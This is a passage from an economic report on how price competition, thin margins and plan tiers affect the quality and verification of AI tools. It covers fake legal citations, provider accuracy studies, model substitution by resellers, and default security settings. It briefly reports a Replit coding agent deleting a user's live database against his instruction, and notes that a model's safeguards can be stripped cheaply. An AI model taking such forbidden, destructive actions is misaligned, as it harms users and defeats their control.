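The fines are often too small to justify the two-hour check. Among the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 158 with a payment of more than $1, and the median was $3,000. If each of those payments were $3,000, the average across all 587 entries would be about $800. At that average, the ten-minute check pays for itself if an unchecked brief has more than a 6 per cent chance of reaching the list, and the two-hour check only if the chance is at least about 75 per cent. Some penalties are far larger than the median, so $800 understates the average payment, but the chance of appearing on the list seems to be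 tiny.

Lawyers have other reasons to check. Vaquill counted 116 entries with a professional sanction, such as a suspension, and a well-argued brief is more likely to win. Even a $3,000 payment can hurt, since the median cost of an entire case to the plaintiff was $15,000, including lawyers' fees, in the federal cases that Lee and Willging studied. Still, a lawyer who thought only about fines would check only that the cited cases existed, leaving subtler errors for someone else to find.

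### Who paid in one Oregon case

The largest penalty against US lawyers on Charlotin's list came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon. According to The Small Firm Brief, a newsletter for lawyers, the plaintiffs' lawyers cited 15 cases that didn't exist and attributed eight invented quotations to real cases. Vaquill adds that the lawyers later deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims based on them, which the court called a cover-up.

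The lawyers paid $110,204, and the court referred the matter to the state bar for possible discipline. Checking all 23 items at six minutes each would have taken them less than two and a half hours.

Their clients probably lost more than money, because the court dismissed the clients' claims with prejudice, so they can't bring them again. How much they lost depends on whether they would otherwise have won. To recover anything, they would have to sue their own lawyers and prove that the original case had been worth something.

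The opponents had to pay lawyers to investigate cases that didn't exist. Vaquill notes that the sums on the list combine fines with awards of legal fees, so part of the $110,204 may have reimbursed the opponents. In another case, reported in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, the judge ordered a lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs and barred him from representing the plaintiffs any further, which left them in need of a new lawyer.

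The court in Oregon also spent time on the fake citations, at taxpayers' expense. This delays people with no connection to the case, because a judge searching for nonexistent precedents has less time to hear their disputes. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that judges have complained that fake citations distract them from the merits of their cases.

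## Price competition among AI vendors and its effect on unseen quality

A buyer who doesn't check an AI tool relies on the vendor to have done so. Testing costs the vendor money, and a buyer who can see the price but not the testing may choose the cheapest tool. In theory, this can lower quality across the market. The measurements so far are mixed. Among companies that openly sell access to the same AI model, price is almost unrelated to accuracy, but some unofficial discount resellers seem to have sold a different model from the one they advertised.

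### Why careful vendors can lose to careless ones

The economist George Akerlof explained the basic problem in 1970 with the example of used cars, some of which are "lemons" with hidden faults. The same reasoning applies to AI scribes. Suppose half of all vendors test their scribe thoroughly. A year's use of a tested scribe is worth $12,000 to a clinic and costs the vendor $9,000 to supply. An untested scribe is worth $5,000 and costs $3,000 to supply.

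If clinics could tell tested scribes from untested ones, both kinds would sell. A clinic that can't tell will pay at most the average value, $8,500. At that price careful vendors lose $500 on every sale, so they leave the market or stop testing. Clinics then realise that only untested scribes remain and refuse to pay more than $5,000, and competition pushes the price down towards $3,000.

If more than about 57 per cent of vendors tested their scribes, the average value would exceed $9,000 and careful vendors could stay in business. But each could still save $6,000 a sale by dropping the tests, and clinics wouldn't notice the difference.

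The problem would exist even if clinics weren't short of money, because a clinic with a 20 per cent margin would also refuse to pay extra for testing it can't see. Thin margins make the problem worse if they stop clinics from running their own tests, which are one of the few ways to tell a good AI scribe from a bad one.

### Quality that stays hidden after use

A clinic might use a bad AI scribe for years without learning which symptoms it left out of patients' notes. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products and services, such as medical treatment and car repairs, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them.

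In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) tested a market of this kind with both people and AI models as sellers. Each customer had a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and gained 10 points if a seller solved it. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only small problems, while a thorough treatment cost 6 and solved both. Only the seller knew which problem the customer had. Customers could instead stay out of the market and keep 1.6 points.

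Standard theory predicts that competition will make this market cheap and bad:

1. A seller who charges 7 points for the thorough treatment can secretly provide the cheap one, and earn 5 points instead of 1.
2. Customers expect this, so they assume they will get the cheap treatment. It works half the time, which makes it worth 5 points on average.
3. Since customers give up 1.6 points by taking part, they will pay at most 3.4.
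4. Prices are whole numbers, so sellers undercut each other until the price reaches 3. This covers the cost of the cheap treatment but not the thorough one.

The four sellers and four customers together earn 12 points, but they would earn 24 if every customer got the right treatment. Theory also predicts that the total will rise to 24 if sellers are liable, meaning that they must solve the customer's problem.

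When AI models played both sellers and customers, the market failed in a different way. Erlei ran 40 simulated markets under each set of rules, using a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude. Without liability, the sellers charged more than a wary customer would pay, competition didn't bring prices down, and no customer bought anything. With liability, every customer bought.

Human customers were more trusting. Without liability, 66 per cent of them bought from human sellers and 44 per cent from AI sellers that had no earlier market data to learn from. With liability, the figure was 78 per cent for both. In a further experiment, human sellers could choose an AI model's goal and let it act for them. When customers could see that goal, the market worked well even without liability, but the benefit disappeared when the goal was hidden.

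Each market lasted only one round, so sellers had no reputation to protect. The AI models also sold a treatment, while a real vendor sells an AI tool that somebody else uses. The experiment is therefore better evidence about liability and trust than about how much competition lowers the quality of AI products.

### What rewards a careful vendor

Real vendors want their customers to renew. Suppose a vendor earns a profit of m per user each year and could save a further g by testing less. Each year, there is a probability d that the customer notices the lower quality and leaves for good. At an interest rate of r, a careful vendor's future profits are worth m/r today, and a careless vendor's are worth (m + g)/(r + d). Careful testing pays off if:

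d > r × g/m

With an interest rate of 10 per cent, a profit of $20 and a saving of $20, a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year is just enough to keep the vendor honest. If price competition cuts the profit to $4, the chance has to be 50 per cent. A thin margin therefore weakens a vendor's concern for its reputation, just as it does a buyer's. If a scribe's omissions rarely come to light, reputation may give little protection at any price.

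A large customer can protect smaller ones. If a hospital system that brings a vendor $500,000 of profit a year won't renew without a $300,000 test, the vendor should pay for the test. A rural clinic that uses the same AI scribe then benefits without paying for the test. It benefits less if its patients are very different from the hospital system's, or if the vendor keeps its safest features for customers on higher-priced plans.

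Published benchmarks, which score AI models on a standard set of questions, can help buyers who can't test models themselves, but a good score doesn't guarantee good results on a buyer's own work. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a dishonest service could recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the model it advertises.

Competition can also affect how much AI owners spend on verification. In Pinter's model, owners as a group can buy too much or too little verification. But if misbehaving AI creates a risk of losses across the economy, people gain when owners move a little spending from AI capacity to verification. Without that risk, the shift makes no difference.

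Owners' choices can leave a lot of misbehaviour unchecked. In Pinter's numerical example, AI agents still divert about 37 per cent of their capacity from useful work, although the parameters are only illustrative. The model has no competing AI vendors, so it can't show whether price competition among them would lower quality. Pinter suggests that the freedom to switch to a better-behaved AI model could also curb misbehaviour, but leaves the question to future research.

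### Price and accuracy among services that run the same model

Open-weight models allow a fairly clean test of whether a low price means low quality. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's answers, so any company can run the model and sell access to it. Two companies can advertise the same model at very different prices. Some companies may save money by storing the weights less precisely, which can make the model less accurate. Others may set up the software badly.

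*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared services running six open-weight models on three tasks: classifying text, extracting information and solving multi-step maths problems, for a total of 18 combinations of model and task. For the same model and task, the most expensive service cost up to 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. A service counted as acceptable if its accuracy was within five percentage points of the best service's for that model and task.

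| How the buyer chooses | Cost, relative to the cheapest service | Combinations in which the choice was not accurate enough |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cheapest | 1.00 | 28% |
| Always the dearest | 3.67 | 17% |
| The cheapest that passes a test | 1.57 | 0% |

The cheapest services did only slightly worse than the most expensive, with five failures compared to three. The last row is necessarily zero because He and colleagues chose and judged the services on the same results. When they chose services from one round of testing and judged them on a later round, all nine services they could compare were still acceptable.

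Accuracy varied much more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Every service scored 100 per cent at classifying text, whichever model it ran. On maths problems, 11 services running Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored between 40 and 75 per cent. A buyer that tested a service only on simple questions could easily miss the difference.

The small tests can detect only large gaps, so He and colleagues also used standard benchmarks, with 100 to 150 questions for each service and task. The typical correlation between price and accuracy was 0.05, which is practically none, but more expensive services were faster in all 21 comparisons.

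Testing could still protect buyers from poor results. In a simulation by He and colleagues, a buyer sent easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, always using the cheapest service. The buyer sent 56 per cent of general-knowledge questions and 58 per cent of programming tasks to services that weren't accurate enough. Avoiding those services raised the buyer's bill by about 3 per cent for general-knowledge questions and 19 per cent for programming tasks, not counting the cost of identifying them.

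One test isn't enough, however, because the best choice of service can change within weeks. He and colleagues repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round. The best choice changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases over the first period and in 2 of 18 over the second, usually because a service had become available or unavailable. List prices rarely changed, so a buyer watching only prices would have missed most of these shifts. All the requests went through one intermediary from one location, and He and colleagues don't claim to know why some services did badly.

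*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) examined one likely cause of lower quality, which is storing a model's weights less precisely. It compared 19 services running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B, at prices from $0.20 to $0.65 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The six services that stored the weights less precisely scored on average 5.5 points lower than the other 13 on one set of maths problems and 9 points lower on a harder set. Simple general-knowledge tests showed no gap.

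Some services disclose the lower precision in the product's name, so buyers can at least know what they are choosing. Gao and colleagues don't report whether the six were cheaper than the rest. All three researchers have ties to an AI company, OpenMesh AI. They give two different figures for the largest gap on the harder maths test, 12.5 points and 9.5 points.

Price competition may also be weaker than the theory assumes. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied services in late 2025 and found that list prices often clustered near the developer's own price, while speed, reliability and the amount of text a service could handle varied more. If prices cluster this way, a service that saves money by lowering quality may keep the savings as profit, so its customers get worse answers without a discount. Li and colleagues didn't test the accuracy of the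 answers, and they collected their data through their own company's service.

### Services that may not run the advertised model

A vendor can also save money by secretly using a cheaper model, which is especially tempting if its own margin is thin. Suppose a service charges $1 for a batch of requests that costs 97 cents to process. If it sends a tenth of the requests to a model that costs 70 per cent less to run, it saves about 7 cents, and its profit rises from 3 cents to about 10. Nine out of ten answers still come from the model customers paid for, so most customers would suspect nothing.

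The strongest evidence of substitution concerns unofficial resellers. Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models, and some don't sell access in every country. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 services that claimed to offer these models indirectly, often at a discount. They tested three popular ones by comparing their answers with those from the official services. They also checked the answers for the advertised model's statistical "fingerprint".

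Of 24 model offerings tested from resellers, 11 failed the fingerprint check and three more differed substantially from the official model. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84 per cent right through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The resellers' scores for harmful answers ranged from below the official model's to nearly twice as high, so a buyer couldn't rely on safety tests of the official model either.

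Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint can't prove which model produced an answer, and they don't extend the results to the other 14 resellers. Unlike a typical hospital or law firm, many of the buyers used the resellers to get around restrictions in their own country. Even so, the 17 services appeared in 187 academic papers, so experts in AI were relying on sellers they couldn't easily check.

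Reputation and liability are weak deterrents to fraud in this market. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper, so a customer who discovered the fraud might have had nobody to sue.

Checking a service that claims to run an open-weight model is easier, because the buyer can run the same model for comparison. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes one such test. The auditor sends a service 200 different requests and uses its own copy of the model to calculate how surprising each answer is. If the total surprise in an answer is S, the amount expected from the genuine model is H, and the usual variation has a standard deviation of σ, the answer's score is:

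z = (S − H)/σ

Honest services use different settings, some of which make all their answers more varied. The test adjusts for this, then counts the answers that score above 3, because a service that secretly uses another model for some requests should produce a few very unusual answers among many normal ones. The auditor flags the service if it has more of these high-scoring answers than the genuine model would normally produce under a range of honest settings.

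The test needed 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, and two to eight minutes of computing on one specialised chip. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a different model answered a tenth of the requests, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, it never detected an older version of the same model. These substitutions were staged for the study, so the results don't show how often real services cheat.

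At that price, even a buyer with a very thin margin can afford the test. Finding someone who can run an AI model and interpret the results is harder, and a small practice probably can't do it. The test also can't show whether the genuine model is accurate enough for the buyer's work.

### A developer that checks other companies' services

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, publishes tests for companies that run its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported unexpectedly poor results. Moonshot compared its service with other companies' services and found widespread differences. Many of the reported problems came from incorrect settings, so a poor result isn't necessarily evidence of cheating.

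An engineer had a similar experience with vLLM, a popular program for running AI models. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, Moonshot's official service made no formatting errors in 4,000 test requests, 1,286 of which led the model to use another piece of software. The engineer's first attempt to run the same model with vLLM produced very different results. A low-cost vendor could also fail to match the official service without meaning to deceive anyone.

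Moonshot's full set of tests covers reading images, solving long maths problems, using other software and writing code. Running it took about 15 hours on two servers with eight specialised chips each, or 240 chip-hours. This would cost $720 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. A company that serves thousands of customers could afford that, but few small buyers would pay it every month.

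Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* notes that buyers often put speed and cost first and may overlook differences in accuracy. Moonshot plans to publish a continuing leaderboard of the verifier's results, which could solve part of the lemons problem by letting buyers see which services are accurate. It also gives vendors early access to new models so that they can fix problems before customers notice them. Moonshot has an interest in the outcome, since it sells access to the same models and competes with the vendors it ranks. It also wants to protect Kimi's reputation, which suffers when another company runs the model badly.

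### The move to cheap Chinese models

Buyers can also save money by switching to a cheaper model. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. It found that companies were adopting these models because they cost little, were easy to customise and performed almost as well as the best models, and that no American open-weight model could compete on both price and performance (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). If that is right, these companies weren't knowingly accepting much lower quality to save money.

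IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to run an assistant for guests and hosts and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers. Airbnb is highly profitable, so a preference for cheap models isn't limited to companies with thin margins.

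The two companies also had staff who could test the models, and the committees reviewed internal evaluation records. A small retailer that buys a chatbot built on the same model may not know where the model came from. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can adapt and rename an open-weight model without disclosing its origin, which makes it hard for a later buyer to know what to ask about it.

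The safety findings in the House report mostly concern how the models could help attackers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged a model from the Chinese company Zhipu to be the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks. An unnamed American AI developer reported that the model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The committees add that anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

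These findings matter for national security, but they are weak evidence of whether such a model can safely answer customers' questions. A model could be a reliable customer service assistant or give customers dangerous advice, whether or not it is good at hacking. A company that wants to use such a model would need to test it on its own customers' questions and check what data and systems the model can reach.

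The evaluators also have their own interests. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricts American exports to Zhipu, and the unnamed developer competes with Chinese models. The committees' announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), makes the chairs' position clear. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who call the inquiry politically motivated and warn that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

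Chinese models have proved accurate in independent tests, but those tests don't show whether the models are safe. In small tests by He and colleagues, services running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 100 per cent on maths problems, while those running American models from Meta and Google scored between 40 and 85 per cent. The DeepSeek model is much larger, so the comparison doesn't show that Chinese developers build better models of the same size.

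According to IANS, the committees acknowledged that running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Dependence on the model remains a risk. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model in a larger system could take six months.

Taxpayers could end up paying for some of these replacements. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The buyers were mostly small, rural phone companies, which chose the equipment because it was affordable and worked. They kept buying it after a different House committee warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. Taxpayers therefore paid to deal with a risk that hadn't affected the buying decisions of the companies that benefited from the low price.

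## Safety features in higher-priced plans, and the role of default settings

A vendor may run the same model for all its customers but offer some safety features only on more expensive plans. For most firms, these features now cost little compared with the skilled time needed to set them up, though very small firms can still face a steep price increase. Safer default settings can help because they protect buyers who never open the settings page.

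### Why vendors hold features back

Economists use the term "versioning" for selling several versions of a product so that customers who value it more will pay more. The cheaper version sometimes lacks a feature that would cost the vendor almost nothing to include.

Suppose an AI vendor's small customers have 10,000 users in total and its large customers have another 10,000. Small customers will pay $20 a month per user for the tool and $3 more for an audit log. Large customers will pay $25 for the tool and $30 more for the log, because their regulators and clients ask for one. Supplying the log costs the vendor $1 per user.

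| What the vendor sells | Who buys | Monthly income after the cost of the log |
|---|---|---|
| One plan with the log, at $23 | Everyone | $440,000 |
| One plan with the log, at $55 | Large customers | $540,000 |
| A basic plan at $20 and a plan with the log at $50 | Everyone | $690,000 |

The vendor earns most by selling two plans and leaving the log out of the basic one. If the basic plan included the log, large customers would switch to it to save money. Small customers therefore go without a log that is worth $3 to them and costs $1 to supply. The loss is larger if the log would also protect people outside the firm, since a firm that bears only a small share of their losses gives those losses little weight when it decides what to pay.

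Versioning also helps small customers in this example. If the vendor could sell only one plan, it would charge $55, and these customers would have no tool.

Security features are well suited to higher-priced plans because large companies value them far more than small ones do, and a tool without them is just as useful for everyday work. If a vendor made its cheap plan less accurate instead, small customers might notice and leave.

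A vendor that can tell large customers from small ones has less reason to withhold features. In the example, it could sell the log to small customers for $23 and to large ones for $55, and earn $760,000. Microsoft did something similar with its AI assistant, Copilot, when it announced a small-business version at $21 per user per month and promised the same functions. Anthropic limits its Team plan to 150 users but still leaves out the audit log, perhaps because a 100-person investment firm would pay as much for a log as a large company would.

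### The precedent of single sign-on

Single sign-on gives each employee one managed login for all of a firm's software, so when someone leaves, the firm can close one account instead of twenty. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) investigated why small firms often do without it and track passwords in spreadsheets.

For *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024), CISA reviewed earlier research and spoke to vendors, IT service companies, network auditors and smaller firms. It found the first participants through existing contacts and market research, asked them to suggest others, and stopped when new conversations added nothing. CISA doesn't report how many people took part, and it warns that the results may not apply to small firms in general. The firms it chose had adopted single sign-on or were considering it, so it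 probably missed many with no interest in it.

Customers complained about a "single sign-on tax" because vendors often sold single sign-on only in premium plans, with other features that small firms didn't want. Some vendors also required customers to pay for a minimum number of users, which could exceed the number of people at the firm. CISA's study gives no prices, so it doesn't show how large the tax was.

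Skill was another obstacle. Customers described the instructions as incomplete, vague and often inaccurate, and even experienced users had to contact the vendor's support staff repeatedly. Some firms would also have had to replace old software first. CISA says firms often have outdated systems because they have been short of money for years, and may be unable to pay for an upgrade even when its benefits exceed its cost. A buyer without cash or credit would behave this way, but CISA didn't compare firms by profit.

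Vendors disagreed with much of this. They thought the price was fair, pointed to cheaper bundles and a range of plans, and believed their training materials were good enough. They usually assigned their own staff to an installation, and CISA suggests they could be unaware of a customer's trouble with it.

Livingston and Lord summarise the study for CISA in *Why SMBs Don't Deploy Single Sign On (SSO)* and argue that basic security should be a customer's right rather than a luxury. But the customers' complaints suggest that a feature can be cheap to supply but expensive to support. A vendor that added single sign-on to its cheapest plan would have to help many more inexperienced customers set it up.

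A breach in 2023 led Microsoft to stop charging extra for some of its security logs. Hackers linked to China had read email at several US government agencies. The State Department noticed because it paid for a more expensive licence, which recorded when someone opened an email. Its warning to Microsoft also helped other victims, some of which had cheaper licences without those records. That July, after talks with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Microsoft promised to give customers with cheaper licences more of these logs and to keep standard logs for 180 days instead of 90.

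### What the main AI plans include

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all included single sign-on in their entry-level business plans. The vendors differ more in whether those plans record what staff do with the tool. Prices in the table are per user per month on a yearly contract.

| Vendor | Entry-level business plan | Record of staff activity in that plan | What more expensive products add |
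|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Team: $20, at least 2 users | Usage statistics, but no audit log | Claude Enterprise: audit logs, Compliance API, custom data retention |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Business: $20, at least 2 users | Usage statistics, but no compliance logs | ChatGPT Enterprise: compliance logs, custom data retention |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Business Basic: $7, no minimum | Audit log that covers Copilot | Business Premium with Copilot, $32: tools to stop leaks of sensitive data |
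| Google | Workspace Business Starter: no minimum | Log reports, once the firm has verified its web domain | Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus: the customer's own encryption keys, choice of where to store data |

A Compliance API lets a firm's own software collect chat histories, uploaded files and activity records from the vendor. Custom data retention lets the firm decide how long the vendor keeps its chats. OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's Compliance API is also limited to its larger plans, and OpenAI keeps the logs for only 30 days, according to its *Compliance API documentation*. A firm that discovers an error three months later will have no log to consult unless it downloaded copies.

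The plans aren't exact equivalents. Microsoft's $7 plan includes a general AI chat but not Copilot inside Word and Excel, which starts at $23.50. Google includes its Gemini assistant in Workspace Business Starter and offers the same log reports in all three Business editions. Gemini Enterprise is a separate product, and the information on limits to its more advanced controls comes from a reseller's page, PointStar's *Gemini Enterprise*. Anthropic's descriptions of its own plans conflict, since its plan table lists role-based access controls only under Enterprise, while its *What is the Team plan?* includes them in Team.

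Some small health care buyers have to choose the larger plans. Under US privacy law, a clinic generally needs a special agreement with any vendor that handles its patients' records. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview* directs customers who need one to its contract sales, and Anthropic's agreement for health data is available only in Enterprise. A two-doctor clinic could afford two $20 seats but couldn't properly use them for patient records.

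Free plans have far fewer controls. Neither Claude's nor ChatGPT's includes single sign-on, an audit log or central administration. Both include web search, which can help users check a claim against its source. Free users' chats can be used for training unless they opt out, while chats on the business plans are excluded unless the customer opts in.

### The cost for an eight-person firm

An eight-person firm pays $1,920 a year for Claude Team. To get the audit log, it needs Enterprise. According to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, a firm must pay for at least 20 seats if it buys online, or 50 if it buys through the sales team. Runbear, a software company, gives the price in November 2026 as $20 per seat per month. The firm would therefore pay $4,800 a year if it bought online, or $50 a month for each of its eight users. Anthropic also charges Enterprise customers separately for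 all their usage, whereas a Team seat includes a set amount.

| Plan | Yearly cost for eight people | Audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Team | $1,920 | No |
| Claude Enterprise | $4,800 plus usage | Yes |
| ChatGPT Business | $1,920 | No |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard with Copilot | $2,256 | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 Business Premium with Copilot | $3,072 | Yes |

ChatGPT Enterprise isn't in the table because OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Enterprise?* refers buyers to the sales team, which negotiates the price. A firm that mainly wants a log can get one from Microsoft, along with Word and Excel, for $336 more than Claude Team costs. Switching may still be a bad idea if Claude does the firm's work better.

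Small firms pay extra because of the minimum number of seats, whatever their margin. A firm with 20 users pays $4,800 for seats in either Claude plan, so its only extra cost for the log is the separate charge for usage. A firm with eight users also pays $2,880 for 12 empty seats.

A thin margin makes that cost harder to bear. Suppose an eight-person restaurant has sales of $800,000 and a margin of 2.8 per cent, which gives it a profit of $22,400. Paying for the unused seats in the plan would take 13 per cent of that profit. A consultancy with the same staff and sales but a 20 per cent margin would lose less than 2 per cent of its profit. The restaurant is therefore more likely to lack the cash for the log.

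Access to these features has become cheaper. In May 2026 Anthropic still required at least five users for Team, according to *Claude Team vs Enterprise* (2026), so single sign-on cost at least $100 a month. The minimum is now two users, which lowers that cost to $40. Runbear adds that Enterprise seats were more expensive until late 2025, although they included some usage.

### Which features help to check the output

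Most of the features in these plans control who can use the tool or protect the firm's data. None of them checks whether the answers are right, so a firm could buy the most expensive plan and still not verify anything its staff send to customers.

An audit log can help explain an error that someone has already found. According to Microsoft's guide to Copilot's logs, each record shows who used Copilot, when and in which program, which files it opened, and whether the user seemed to be trying to get around its safeguards. The record identifies each message by a number but doesn't include its text. If someone noticed that Copilot had quoted a customer the wrong price, the log might show that it had opened last year's price list.

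The Compliance API is more useful for verification because it gives a firm the chats themselves. A company with 5,000 employees could use it to draw a random sample of 200 answers each month and have an expert check them. An eight-person firm can do much the same without the API by asking each employee to save 25 answers, though employees may leave out answers that embarrass them.

### Content filters and other charges per use

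Some safety features cost a little each time a firm uses them. A business that builds its own chatbot on a cloud platform can add content filters to block, for example, abusive language or attempts to get around the chatbot's safeguards. In December 2024 Amazon cut the price of its filters to 15 cents per 1,000 units of text, where a unit is up to 1,000 characters. At that price, a shop whose chatbot answers 100,000 short questions a year would pay $30, assuming one unit for each question and one for each answer.

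Microsoft's charges for screening messages against a company's rules are also low. Around 2025, its price list showed $300 per million text records for the standard version and $500 for the premium one. The shop would therefore pay $60 or $100 for the same 200,000 messages, which it could afford even on a very thin margin. Having a person review each answer at $2, as in the earlier billing example, would cost $200,000. But a filter that blocks insults doesn't check whether an answer states the refund policy correctly.

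Per-use charges can also discourage a firm from monitoring another company's AI. Microsoft logs the use of its own AI products automatically and at no extra cost. If a firm wants Microsoft's system to log the use of other companies' AI tools, it has to switch the feature on and pay for each record. The charge may reflect the cost of collecting the data, but it also gives firms a reason to choose Copilot.

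Small firms can buy broader protection as well. Microsoft has offered customers of its Business Premium plan a package of data protection tools for $10 per user per month, a package of defences against attackers at the same price, and both for $15. Both packages together would cost the eight-person firm $1,440 a year on top of the price of the plan.

### Setting up an AI agent

An AI agent, which takes actions as well as answering questions, needs more careful configuration than a chatbot. Suppose the restaurant has an agent that orders supplies. Its permissions should let it read the stock list and place orders, but not change a supplier's bank details. It should have no access to payroll files, so that it can't leak them. A spending limit of $500 a day caps the loss from mistaken orders. An approval step requires a person to agree before the agent does anything unusual, such as buying from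 a new supplier.

If the agent places 30 orders a week and the owner spends two minutes approving each one, she spends 52 hours a year on approvals. If she approves only the five largest each week and relies on the daily limit for the rest, she spends about nine.

The cheaper plans include several useful controls. Claude Team lets administrators decide which outside programs Claude can connect to. Claude Team and Enterprise both have spending caps, and ChatGPT Business has spending controls too. These caps limit only what a firm pays the vendor for AI, so the restaurant would need to arrange with its bank or supplier to limit what an agent can spend with the firm's credit card.

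Someone also has to understand how the settings work together. According to OpenAI's *Managing your tenant in Admin Console*, a website built with ChatGPT can draw on visitors' connected apps, such as their email, only if the organisation, the workspace and the individual app all allow it and each visitor agrees. If the organisation has never set a policy, the organisation-level setting allows access by default. The other controls still offer protection, but an administrator who doesn't know about the organisation-level setting may think the firm has blocked something that it hasn't.

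Defaults can also affect the bill. Once a firm has verified its domain in a new ChatGPT Enterprise account, employees who sign in with a company email address can automatically receive a full paid seat. OpenAI's setup guide covers such decisions, starting with who will run the system and who needs access.

Suppose an outside specialist charges $150 an hour, needs ten hours to set up the restaurant's agent, and spends an hour a month updating its settings. The first year would cost $3,300, more than the cost of the 12 empty seats in Claude Enterprise. Most of this cost is fixed, so a restaurant chain with an equally thin margin could spread it over hundreds of branches.

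### Exposed and badly configured systems

Poor configuration has already exposed some AI systems to strangers. In 2025, researchers at Cisco, a network equipment company, searched the internet for computers running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models. They found more than 1,100 that outsiders could reach, and about a fifth of these had a model that anyone could use without permission. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so many of the owners had probably changed that setting without adding any protection. Safe defaults don't protect users who have to override them and don't know what else to change.

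IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches covered about 600 organisations that had suffered one. Thirteen per cent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of that group lacked proper controls on access to their AI. IBM didn't report how many organisations without an AI breach also lacked those controls. If nearly all of them did, the missing controls might explain little about why the AI breaches happened.

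An accident in July 2025 shows why permissions matter more than instructions. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, told a coding agent from the company Replit not to make any changes without his approval. The agent deleted his live database anyway, which it could do because his instruction hadn't removed its access. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, which protects customers who would never have thought to do it themselves.

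None of these cases connects poor configuration to thin margins. The owners of the exposed Ollama computers could be students, small shops or large companies.

### Evidence that safer defaults work

The best figures on default settings come from ordinary online accounts. In late 2021 Google automatically turned on two-step login, which asks for a second proof of identity, for more than 150 million people. It later reported that the number of hacked accounts in this group fell by half. Microsoft reported in 2022 that organisations with its default security settings, which also include a second login step, suffered 80 per cent fewer compromises than its customers as a whole.

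Both companies were reporting on their own products, and neither ran a controlled experiment. Google started with people who had already given it backup contact details, and they may have been more careful than average. Many of the organisations in Microsoft's figure were new customers, which may have had fewer old systems for hackers to exploit. Still, the effects are large, and these differences seem unlikely to explain all of them. The change also required very little skilled work from customers.

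Safer defaults for AI agents could work in a similar way. A vendor could start every agent with read-only access, a low spending limit and an approval step for payments, and let customers loosen these settings as they gain confidence. Vendors have a reason to hesitate, since an agent that keeps asking for permission seems less impressive in its first week than one that does the work without asking. Some customers would also approve every request without reading it, or turn the approval step off.

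### Price, skill or lack of interest

Price puts some firms off. An eight-person firm that has to buy 12 empty seats could reasonably decide that an audit log isn't worth the price. But price can't explain why firms ignore features they already have. Copilot's logs are free and on by default, and Microsoft keeps them for 180 days. Yet CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), written for the IT companies that manage small firms' systems, says that most of these IT companies never look at the logs. This is one practitioner's opinion, without figures, but it fits CISA's finding that customers tend to put off single sign-on until something goes wrong.

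A firm has to overcome all three obstacles before it uses a feature. Suppose that half of small firms can afford one, 40 per cent have the skill to set it up and 30 per cent care enough to bother. If these are unrelated, 6 per cent of firms would use it. Making it free would raise the figure to 12 per cent, and also setting it up for them would raise it to 30 per cent. In practice the obstacles overlap, and a thin margin could contribute to all three. A firm with money can hire someone with the skill, and a manager who seems uninterested may be short-staffed and have no time.

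A vendor could find out which obstacle matters most by giving one group of small firms a free safety feature and another group the feature with free installation. Comparing firms of the same size with different margins would show whether low profits make a difference. Neither CISA nor the vendors have published such a test.

The answer probably depends on the feature. A default spending cap protects a restaurant even if the owner has never heard of it, but a log is useful only if somebody reads it. The restaurant has to pay for that person's time whichever plan it buys.

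## Contracts, liability and insurance: how the cost is passed on

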